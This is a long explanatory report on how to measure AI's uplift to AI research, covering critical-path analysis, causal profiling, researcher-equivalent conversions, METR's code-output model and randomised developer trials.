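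That correction works when the weight changes gradually, but a parallel step can make the weight drop suddenly. In the worked project, coding has a weight of 0.29 before AI and zero afterwards. The average of these weights predicts that cutting coding from 10 days to 1 will make the project 1.4 times faster, but the actual speedup is 1.06 because only the first 2 days saved shorten the project. Cost shares may therefore give a reasonable estimate for a whole company, where such jumps average out across many projects, but a very poor one for a single project.

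### Finding bottlenecks by simulated speedups

Software engineers have the same difficulty with programs that do several things at once. An ordinary profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, can point them to code that isn't slowing the program down. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) gives the example of two functions that run side by side, one for about 6.7 seconds and the other for about 6.4. A profiler attributes roughly half of the running time to each. Yet removing the longer function would make the program only 4.5% faster, because the other function would become the new critical path, and removing the shorter one would not make the program any faster.

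Their alternative, *causal profiling*, measures how much a speedup would help before anyone has achieved it. Whenever a chosen line of code runs, the profiler briefly pauses everything else running at the same time, which makes the line faster relative to the rest of the program. Subtracting the pauses from the total running time gives the time the program would have taken if the line had actually been faster.

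The arithmetic also works for the research project. To calculate how long the project would take if coding took 1 day instead of 10, we leave coding at 10 days but have the colleague pause data preparation for 9 days. The data are then ready after 17 days instead of 8, and the project ends on day 42. Subtracting the 9 days of pauses gives 33 days, the same answer as before.

Curtsinger and Berger's profiler, Coz, randomly picks a line of code and a size of speedup to test, then counts how often the program completes a unit of work. Using it, they made the database SQLite 25% faster and six benchmark programs up to 68% faster, usually by changing fewer than ten lines. Coz also found lines that would slow the program down if they ran faster, because they would compete with the critical path for a shared resource. Research may have steps like this. If faster coding floods reviewers with changes,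 an urgent one may have to wait behind many minor ones.

A laboratory could hardly pause its staff at random, and it does not repeat the same work thousands of times as a program does, but people can imagine a slowdown. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much less progress a company would make with the same total compute but far less working time and fewer researchers. They argue that if it would make much less, then a large workforce of fast automated researchers should make much more. One objection is that imagining a sudden shortage of people exaggerates how much their speed matters, because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to compute. A company that had always had few people and abundant compute would have developed other methods.

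Real interruptions also provide some evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI moved work on its Astra models to more secure environments because of concerns about their hacking abilities. In the following week, the processors allotted to Astra in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. OpenAI interprets this as researchers switching to work they could still do. The figures measure processor use, so they do not show how much the interruption delayed any project. But they suggest that blocking one step changes what people work on, which a fixed graph leaves out.

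### Why research does not follow a fixed graph

The critical path method was designed for projects whose steps are known beforehand, such as putting up a building. Research, however, "goes in cycles," as one researcher told David Owen of Epoch AI in 2024, and nobody knows at the start how many cycles there will be. If one attempt in four succeeds and each takes 35 days, a success takes 140 days on average. Shortening each attempt to 27 days reduces the average to 108 days. Raising the chance of success to one in three instead reduces it to 105 days, without making any step faster. An AI that raised the chance by suggesting better ideas might have almost no share of the critical path.

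Abandoned ideas cause a related problem. A team may test nine ideas that fail before it finds one that works. An analyst who traces the path back from the successful result may leave out the nine failures, even though the team had to rule them out first. AI that helped the team discard them sooner would then get no credit for speeding up the result. But if the analyst includes every failure, the path depends on the order in which the team happened to try its ideas.

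Even within one attempt, the critical path may depend on chance. Suppose data preparation takes 5 days in half of all projects and 11 in the other half, so the average is still 8. Cutting coding from 10 days to 1 then saves 5 days when data preparation takes 5 days and nothing when it takes 11. A planner who used only the average would expect to save 2 days every time.

Projects also share processors. In the worked example, AI has the code and the data ready on day 7. If the company has reserved processors for the training run from day 15, the project waits for 8 days and still takes 35 days. The wait is now on the critical path, but no person or AI is working on it. Moving another team's run out of the way would remove the wait but delay that team.

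A company running many projects may care more about how many it finishes than about how long each one takes. For example, a researcher working alone might have enough processors for one training run at a time, and need 31 days of labour per project without AI and 13 with it. Since the researcher can work on the next project during a training run, AI lets them finish 2.4 times as many projects a year. But AI would not increase the number of projects finished by four researchers sharing the same processors, because they could already keep the processors busy without it, and a 12-day training run limits them to one project every 12 days. The same AI help speeds up a single project by a factor of 1.3, but multiplies the number of finished projects by anything from 1 to 2.4, depending on how many researchers share the processors.

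Finally, a graph can include only the steps that people have thought of. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes bottlenecks that went unrecognised until they began to hold up progress, such as the supply of good reinforcement learning environments and the energy infrastructure for data centres. The article identifies agents' poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck, but leaves open whether such research is on the critical path of AI progress.

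### What anyone has measured

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) provides early evidence of how AI researchers spend their time, based on interviews with eight researchers from companies, non-profit organisations and universities. Their descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning took relatively little time, while coding and debugging took a lot, but they considered all of these essential. Planning may therefore resemble electricity in Baqaee and Farhi's comparison, which makes up a small share of costs but has a large effect if it fails.

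The researchers disagreed widely about how much time automation would save. Owen asked them about an AI that could replace one component of a model with a more efficient version, retrain the model and test it. One participant thought such an AI would automate 60% of their time, and another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". In the full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen wrote that it was unclear how automating tasks would translate into faster projects, and proposed monitoring researchers' time in detail and studying productivity across whole projects. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest. Two participants expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, and the others were more cautious. Two years later, OpenAI reported agents that could complete well-defined research tasks under human direction,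 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, June 2026) proposes a standing inventory of the tasks in AI research and development. It is named after O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. Epoch AI considered O\*NET's own entries too vague for this purpose. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. The new inventory has more than sixty tasks, and Epoch AI rated AI's part in each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, at 4 it does most of the task while a person supervises, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

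Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective and the list as a first attempt. It suggests tracking the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, surveying researchers about their uplift on each task, and sorting companies' usage logs by task. The fraction of tasks automated would have the same weakness as counting code, because a task that takes an hour a month would count as much as one that holds up every project. A critical path also requires durations, dependencies and the number of times a team repeats each task. The list provides common names for the steps, which companies would need before anyone could compare their paths. It may also date quickly. For example, Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can share them in other ways.

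OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' text relies on this inventory, but an agent can produce a lot of text in a step with plenty of slack. It is also difficult to call a step AI's work when people intervene in it. Over roughly the six months before the company's September account, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If an agent works for an hour, waits overnight for an answer and then works for another hour, most of the time on the path is waiting. A company would need a rule for whether to assign that waiting time to the agent, the person or neither.

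Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Human review of that code then became the constraint, according to Anthropic's account in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The critical path method would predict this shift after a large speedup in coding, but the shift does not show how long projects waited for review or how much sooner they finished.

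No AI company or outside evaluator appears to have published a measured critical path. Chan and colleagues did not include one among their proposed metrics, although their records of researchers' time would supply some of the data. METR had closer access to a company than most outsiders when it studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks METR reviewed model performance, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. These sources are better suited to estimating the whole company's pace than to reconstructing single projects. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so an unpublished measurement may exist.

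A company could probably reconstruct part of the critical path for a sample of finished projects. Its systems may already record when someone submitted a change, when a reviewer approved it, and when a training run joined the queue, started and ended. Researchers would have to recall the rest, including why they chose one idea over another and what they were waiting for. Construction firms and their clients make similar reconstructions, called as-built critical paths, when they argue over who caused a delay. Construction steps are far easier to identify than research steps, but the method still drew criticism in a Scottish court case, City Inn v Shepherd Construction (2007), because mistakes are easy to make and a single one can invalidate the whole analysis.

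## Converting AI work into human-researcher equivalents

A company that cannot reconstruct its projects step by step can still measure AI's help in terms of its own staff. The serial uplift is how much faster its researchers would have to work to do equally well without AI, and the parallel uplift is how many times as many researchers it would need. Analysts estimate these numbers either by adding up the work of individual agents or by calculating what uplift could have produced the growth in the company's output.

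### Faster researchers and more researchers

Redwood Research's April 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses both definitions as hypothetical choices. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and Mythos Preview is one of Anthropic's models.) Suppose Anthropic's technical staff lost all AI assistance but got four hours of work done in every hour, whether they were coding, thinking or sitting in meetings. If the company would be indifferent between that and its present situation, its serial uplift is 4. Its parallel uplift is 4 if it would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but four times as many staff, with the same mix of skills and knowledge among the new staff as among the existing ones.

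A parallel uplift speeds up research much less than a serial uplift of the same size. Consider the worked project with a 12-day training run, which takes 35 days without AI. If everyone works ten times as fast, every step except the training run takes a tenth of the time, and the project takes 14.3 days. With ten times as many people, coding and data preparation might split into ten parts and take a day in total. But design, analysis and review may each need one person to follow a line of thought from start to finish. Those steps would still take 13 days, and the project would take 26.

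The extra people could start other projects instead. If the company had enough processors, ten ordinary teams would finish ten projects every 35 days. One team of fast researchers could finish about as many, since each project would need only 3.1 days of their labour. The fast team could also use the first results to choose later projects more wisely, while the ordinary teams would have to choose all ten at the start.

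Economists often summarise this loss in a single number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula in which the rate of progress is proportional to *S*^λ, where *S* is the number of researchers and λ measures how well their efforts add up. If λ is 3/4, ten times as many researchers make 10^0.75, or about 5.6, times the progress. Researchers who are ten times as fast make ten times the progress, ignoring the wait for experiments, so a company would need about 22 times as many ordinary researchers to match them. If λ is 1/2, ten times as many researchers make only about 3.2 times the progress, and matching the fast ones would take 100 times as many.

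Trammell (2026), who heads Epoch AI's economics research, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that even this formula overstates how fast very large workforces can make progress. The formula implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

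Trammell therefore adds a second input, *parallelisation technology*, the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Whichever input is scarcer limits progress. If a company's tools can keep only 500 researchers usefully busy at once, the next 500 add nothing until the tools improve. In AI research, this limit has two sources. First, some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more processors allow more runs side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across promising directions.

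Automated researchers could raise the limit on how many researchers a company can use at once. Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's code and experiment logs without years of training. The gain could be large, but it would happen only once and its size is unknown, so a value of λ estimated from human researchers may be too low for a modest number of agents and too high for millions of them.

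### Adding up the agents

The bottom-up count multiplies the number of agents running at once by their speed and the quality of their work, both relative to a person, then reduces the result to account for coordination. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in August 2026 would make the first factor the equivalent of 310 agents for a group of 100 researchers.

Values for the other factors are mostly guesses. Suppose an agent finishes a task five times as fast as a person, and half of its work is as good as a researcher's and the rest is useless. The agents then do the work of 775 researchers. Adding the 100 people makes 875, a parallel uplift of 8.75. This is equivalent to a serial uplift of 5.1 if λ is 3/4, or 3.0 if λ is 1/2.

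The parallel uplift depends heavily on the guesses because the factors multiply. It is 2.6 if the agents are twice as fast as people and a quarter of their work is useful, but 24 if they are ten times as fast and three-quarters of their work is useful. Both figures assume that the 100 people still do 100 people's worth of research, although they now spend part of the day instructing agents and checking their output. Both figures also count an agent as working whenever it is running, although it may be waiting for a test to finish.

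Multiplying the number of workers by their speed also hides the difference between serial and parallel help. The table compares three workforces with the same product. The last two columns give their rate of progress relative to one researcher at human speed, again excluding time spent waiting for experiments.

| Workforce | Number × speed | Progress if λ = 3/4 | Progress if λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
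| 100 agents at human speed | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 agents at ten times human speed | 100 | 56 | 32 |
| 1 agent at 100 times human speed | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A company that reports only how many hours its agents' work would have taken people could therefore have any of these workforces.

Experiments with groups of AI agents have begun to show how large coordination losses are. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compares a single automated laboratory with three running in parallel, each of which produced 40 papers. The three together cost $280, against $92 for the single one, and reached given levels of accuracy in less time. Counting agents would suggest that research effort had tripled, but the three laboratories achieved less per unit of compute than the single one, partly because they repeated one another's work.

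How agents share their work matters too. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested ways of organising AI agents that write kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. When agents shared findings and had specialised roles, their kernels took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared findings but had no specialised roles. Since the second range reaches higher, sharing alone must have produced slower kernels than no sharing in at least one of the seven comparisons. A likely reason is that agents that see one another's early results can all settle on the same idea too soon.

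Trammell raises a similar worry about copies of one model. Even if every copy were as able as Einstein, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and "a hundred Einsteins" might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but considers today's lack of variety a severe limitation. To measure the losses, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring each group's progress in a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work would supply the most important factor missing from the count from below.

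### Why one researcher is a poor unit

A more basic problem with the unit is that the number of researchers an AI agent is equivalent to depends on the task. Current AI systems are far better than people at some research tasks and much worse at others. Human researchers also differ, but nearly all of them can do most of the job to some standard.

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average in April 2026, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so this 13-fold difference does not mean that the model is worth thirteen people.

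Results on choosing what to do next are more mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

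Even on a single problem, how many researchers an AI agent is equivalent to depends on what is measured. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If the two people worked 40 hours each, they closed more than twice as much of the gap per hour as the agents did, which makes an agent equivalent to less than half a researcher. But the agents closed almost the whole gap, which people might not have done in 800 hours. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

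*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two quantities that a researcher-equivalent combines. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many agents on the same processors, but it doesn't enable them to do tasks they couldn't do before.

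The number of researchers an AI agent is worth depends on the team using it. Suppose a team spends half its time on coding and half on other work, and neither kind of work can substitute for the other. If AI can do all of the coding at negligible cost but none of the other work, a team of ten could spend all its time on the other work and double its output. The AI is then worth ten more people, leaving aside coordination losses. The same AI is worth 100 more people to a team of 100, and it is worth nothing without a team because no one would do the other work.

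One way to avoid using human-researcher equivalents is to compare AI systems with each other. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, and those with the newer model needed 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a 1.8x speedup over the older model on one task, and it does not measure the uplift over working without AI. Another way is to infer uplift from what a company's researchers produce, rather than from the work of individual agents.

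### Working backwards from the growth in code

The best-known attempt starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the report gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would make the rise larger, since output per engineer was flat until 2024 and grew in 2025. The company calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. In the July note for METR that supplied the formula for researcher uplift, Kwa took 2021–2024 as the baseline and asked what uplift an eightfold rise implies.

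Kwa initially assumes that AI helps only with coding, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that coding used to take half of researchers' time. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, researchers still spend half their time on coding. All of the extra code then comes from faster coding, and the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

For other elasticities, researchers move their time, so code output and coding speed no longer grow by the same factor. Let *M* be the growth in a researcher's code output. As before, *g* is the speedup in coding, *b* is the share of time that coding used to take, *t* is the share it takes now, *e* is the elasticity and *U* is the uplift. Output is speed multiplied by time, so

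M = g·t/b

Putting in the best choice of *t* gives

M = g^e / U^(e − 1)

This and the earlier formula for *U* together determine the coding speedup and the uplift for each elasticity. The table gives Kwa's results for *M* = 8 and *b* = 0.5.

| Elasticity *e* | Uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Coding speedup needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | No speedup is enough |
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 3.5% | 114 |
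| 0.5 | 2.75 | 17% | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 32% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 8.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 70% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 95% | 4.2 |

For elasticities from 0.5 to 2, the uplift estimated from output stays between 2.75 and 2.91. Estimating it from an eightfold increase in coding speed would give a much wider range, from 2.2 to 4.5, for the same elasticities. Output is more informative because it also reflects how researchers have shifted their time.

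At low elasticities, researchers spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster. They would then have nearly the whole day for other work. At high elasticities, they spend most of the day coding, and a speedup of less than five is enough to explain the extra code. The larger the coding speedup, the less the code adds, so the two unknowns roughly cancel.

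They cancel this well partly by luck. Kwa shows that, near an elasticity of 1, the proportional change in uplift is approximately

Δ ln U ≈ b(1 − b)·[(ln M)²/2 − ln M]·(e − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when *M* is 7.39, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. If code output had grown 30-fold, the same calculation would give uplifts from 3.5 to 8.5 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. The method will therefore become less precise if code output keeps growing.

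The first row of the table rules out strict complementarity, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, they could at most double that work by giving up coding. Useful code could then also at most double, however fast coding became, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa goes further and argues that the elasticity is at least 0.5. Anything lower would mean that coding had become more than 23 times faster and that researchers at Anthropic now spent less than 17% of their time on it, neither of which Kwa finds believable.

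Records of working time, which Chan and colleagues want companies to keep, would show whether the model fits, though they would hardly change the estimated uplift. For example, if coding still takes half of researchers' time, and trials find that people finish the same coding work five times faster with AI, the model predicts five times as much code. If the company counted eight times as much, the difference would suggest that AI's code was longer than necessary or that the trials were not typical of the company's work.

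### When AI speeds up unimportant code more

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a one-off script for a chart, more than high-stakes code. Kwa therefore built a second version of the model that separates the two. Coding still takes half of researchers' time in this version, but the two kinds of code are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code.

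| Share of old coding time on low-stakes code | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

In the third row, researchers now spend about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code, but that quarter produces nearly three-quarters of all the lines. The number of lines has grown eightfold and the value of the code about sixfold, which reduces the uplift from 2.83 to 2.49. Kwa considers shares below 30% or above 90% implausible and takes 2.33 to 2.66 as the range for the uplift.

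This version depends more on its assumptions than the first does. Varying the elasticity between the two kinds of code from 0.5 to 2 can change the uplift by 11% in the top row and by 17% in the bottom row. The cube root is also an assumption. Uplift could fall below 2 if AI sped up trivial code more than twentyfold and did nothing for important code. Kwa considers this unlikely because people now write so little code of any kind by hand.

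### Longer code, product code and the people counted

Both versions assume that a line of code does as much as it used to. A trial that METR ran in early 2025 provides some evidence against this. It randomly assigned whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task, and ten of them completed tasks both with and without AI allowed. Their finished changes added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by this central estimate, which Kwa calls "sketchy", reduces it to 4.4-fold. The model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

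Kwa doubts that padding accounts for more than about a factor of two. Code per contributor at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code by that first quarter, and Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier, so most of the later growth must have another cause. The argument is reasonable but rests on an impression. Kwa also concedes that faster coding could lead to padding, because researchers no longer have time to read the code. Anthropic could check by having a model remove every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code and comparing how much of each is left.

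Another problem is that Anthropic's count includes code for its products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, as well as code for research. Readers of the note suggested that most of the new code might be product code, which brings in customers but does not make research faster. Kwa accepts that the effect on research would be smaller if the gains were mainly in other work, but does not correct for this.

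The model also depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. They may write extra code for fun or because code is the easiest kind of work to show to others. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes the crudest incentive but not the others. Some of the new code also serves tasks that nobody would have done without AI, and the diminishing returns in Kwa's formula only partly account for this.

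If researchers do misjudge how to spend their time, the argument against strict complementarity also fails. If three-quarters of the new code is useless, useful code has only doubled, which is barely possible under fixed proportions if coding takes almost no time. The eightfold rise alone therefore doesn't show how well code substitutes for other research. Someone who already believes it is a poor substitute can treat the rise as evidence of wasted effort, while Kwa, who trusts researchers to spend their time sensibly, treats it as evidence that code is a fairly good substitute.

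The average also depends on who is counted. Anthropic divides its code by the number of "active contributors", meaning everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. Imagine 100 people who each write 1,000 lines a month and 100 occasional contributors who each write 100, for an average of 550. If the occasional contributors stop coding and drop out of the count, the average rises to 1,000 even though nobody writes more. New contributors who write little would lower the average. Kwa sees no sign of a large change in either direction.

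An average can mislead even if the group stays the same, because uplift grows more slowly than code output. If half of the contributors wrote 15 times as much code as before and the other half wrote the same amount as before, average output would still be eight times as high. But the first half would have an uplift of 3.9 and the second an uplift of 1 (no change), so the average uplift would be 2.4, not the 2.8 calculated from average output.

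### How much of the estimate survives

Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. Rush gives more weight to the problems with the data. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy as people's and about half of it has very little value, useful code has grown about 2.7-fold, not eightfold. Rush is also less confident than Kwa that the choice of which people to count makes little difference.

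The table shows how these corrections affect the simplest version of the model, in which the elasticity is 1. It also varies the share of time spent on coding before AI, which Kwa holds at one half.

| Growth in useful code | Uplift if coding took a third of the time | If it took half | If it took two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (no correction) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4.4 times (Kwa's correction for wordiness) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
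| 2.7 times (Rush's example) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The model handles uncertainty about substitution well, but this is one of the smaller uncertainties. The share of time previously spent on coding matters much more. If it was a third, the uplift is only 2, even if every line of new code is as useful as the old ones.

Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, and that only very large errors would put it below 2. The table does not support the claim about errors. If coding takes half of the time, the uplift is below 2 whenever useful code has grown less than fourfold. Errors that together overstate the growth by more than a factor of two would be enough. Kwa's central estimate for wordiness alone is 1.83, and a modest amount of product code or wasted effort would raise the total overstatement above two.

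The estimates may also be too low, because they all assume that AI helps only with coding. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times faster, the uncorrected uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2, and the one based on Rush's example rises from 1.6 to 1.9. Anthropic's staff reported a larger effect in an internal survey in March, where the median answer was a fourfold increase in output, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

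An independent guess from the same spring was much lower. In April, Redwood Research put Anthropic's serial uplift at about 1.55, with low confidence, and said that a true uplift of 4 would mean that far more powerful AI was much closer than expected. Kwa's simplest formula gives 2.4 for the first quarter of 2026, when code output was 5.8 times its old level. The formula would also give 1.55 if the count of code overstated useful output by a factor of 2.4, which is within the range that Rush considers realistic. But Redwood's guess may be wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's post, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In November, however, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

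Kwa's method still improves on the raw count. It converts an eightfold rise in code into an uplift of perhaps 1.5 to 3 and shows which facts would narrow that range. Anthropic could learn most of those facts from a sample of its own code, with padding removed and research separated from product work, and from any records it has of how researchers spent their time before 2025. Outsiders have only the total, and on that evidence an uplift of 2 is about as likely to be too high as too low.

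## Estimating the time AI saves compared with working without it

An alternative to counting code is to compare how long work takes with and without AI, either by running a trial or by asking people. Both approaches need a counterfactual, which can be the same task, the same person's week, or the same project without AI.

The choice matters because the same help from AI gives a different number under each measure. In the worked project, AI takes over coding and data preparation and does in 3 days what took people 18, so those tasks are six times faster. This leaves people with 13 of the original 31 days of labour, so the same staff could complete 2.4 times as many projects if they had plenty of processors. But each project finishes only 1.3 times faster. An employee could truthfully report any of these three figures as "the speedup from AI".

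Trials usually compare single tasks done with and without AI, and staff surveys are usually meant to cover a person's working week. Hardly anyone has compared whole projects, for the same reasons that nobody has published a measured critical path.

### Last year's tasks or this year's

It is hard to compare a person's week with and without AI because people choose different tasks once AI makes some of them faster. In a May 2026 note, METR (2026) separated three measures. *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times longer the tasks from a typical week before AI take without AI than with it. *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks people choose now. *Uplift in value* is how much more a person's work is worth with AI than without it when they can choose their tasks freely in both cases, and it is the closest of the three to researcher uplift.

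METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The old day's four documents and four pull requests now take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.33. If the engineer still splits the day equally, the new day produces four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The uplift in value is between these two, depending on how well pull requests can replace documents. It is 1.41 if the day's value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. The three measures differ more when AI helps more. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 1.67 for the old day's tasks, 3 for the new day's tasks, and 2.24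 for value by the same formula.

This order follows from the engineer's choices. With AI, the old tasks take three-quarters of the day, so the engineer could do a third more of everything. The engineer chooses a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least as much as a third more of the old tasks. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix in a day but chose the old tasks instead. The old day's work was therefore worth at least two-thirds of the new day's, so the uplift in value cannot exceed 1.5.

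Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the same result for any number of tasks. They assume that people divide their time as well as possible, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Economists have applied this reasoning since the 1920s to cost-of-living measures based on an old and a new basket of goods. The order can reverse if people misjudge where AI helps them, or spend time on AI now to learn it for later.

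Amdahl's formula gives the uplift on old tasks, and Gustafson's gives the uplift on new ones. The table continues the example of the researcher who used to spend half their time coding and now codes eight times faster.

| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
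| 2 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.2 |

If the elasticity is 1, a researcher who honestly estimates how long last week's work would have taken by hand will answer 4.5, although the true uplift is 2.8.

### Cadillac tasks

The overstatement is worst for what METR calls *Cadillac tasks*, which add little value and which people do only because AI has made them easy. Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps once Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. Such an app would once have taken months and now takes minutes, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that he valued them little compared with the effort.

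Suppose an app would take 200 hours to write by hand, takes 1 hour with AI, and is worth 3 hours of its owner's time. The time saved is 199 hours, but the gain is only 2 hours. If the app were harder to write by hand, the time saved would increase and the gain would stay the same, so the time saved can exceed the gain by any amount.

New tasks are not always trivial, however. AI may let a researcher read the logs of a thousand old experiments and find a fault that nobody had time to look for. Comparing times is not much use here either, because without AI nobody would have done the search and the fault would have gone undiscovered.

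Sorting work into the categories that people used before AI only partly solves the problem, because people also change what they do within a category. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that Anthropic's chatbot raises overall productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used it for about 11% of the tasks in the O\*NET database, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for users' requests by 80%. But people who translate documents may bring it mainly the passages it translates well. The 80% saving on those passages would then be far too high for translation as a whole. METR thinks 17% is probably an overestimate for this reason, even though the list of tasks dates from before AI.

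### The trial of early 2025

In a randomised trial, some of the work is done without AI, so nobody has to imagine working without it. The best-known example is the METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Kwa later used this trial to estimate how wordy AI's code is.

The team paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average, and the programmers could use AI on 136 of them. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or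 3.7 Sonnet. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not make them look more productive by lengthening their code or splitting one change into several, as it could in earlier studies that measured the amount of code or the number of pull requests.

The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%. The programmers' mistake was specific to AI. They were not bad at estimating in general, since their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

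Screen recordings showed that with AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the size of the projects, the programmers' expertise and their excessive optimism about AI contributed to the slowdown. They warned against applying the result to unfamiliar or newly started projects, and expected better AI to change it.

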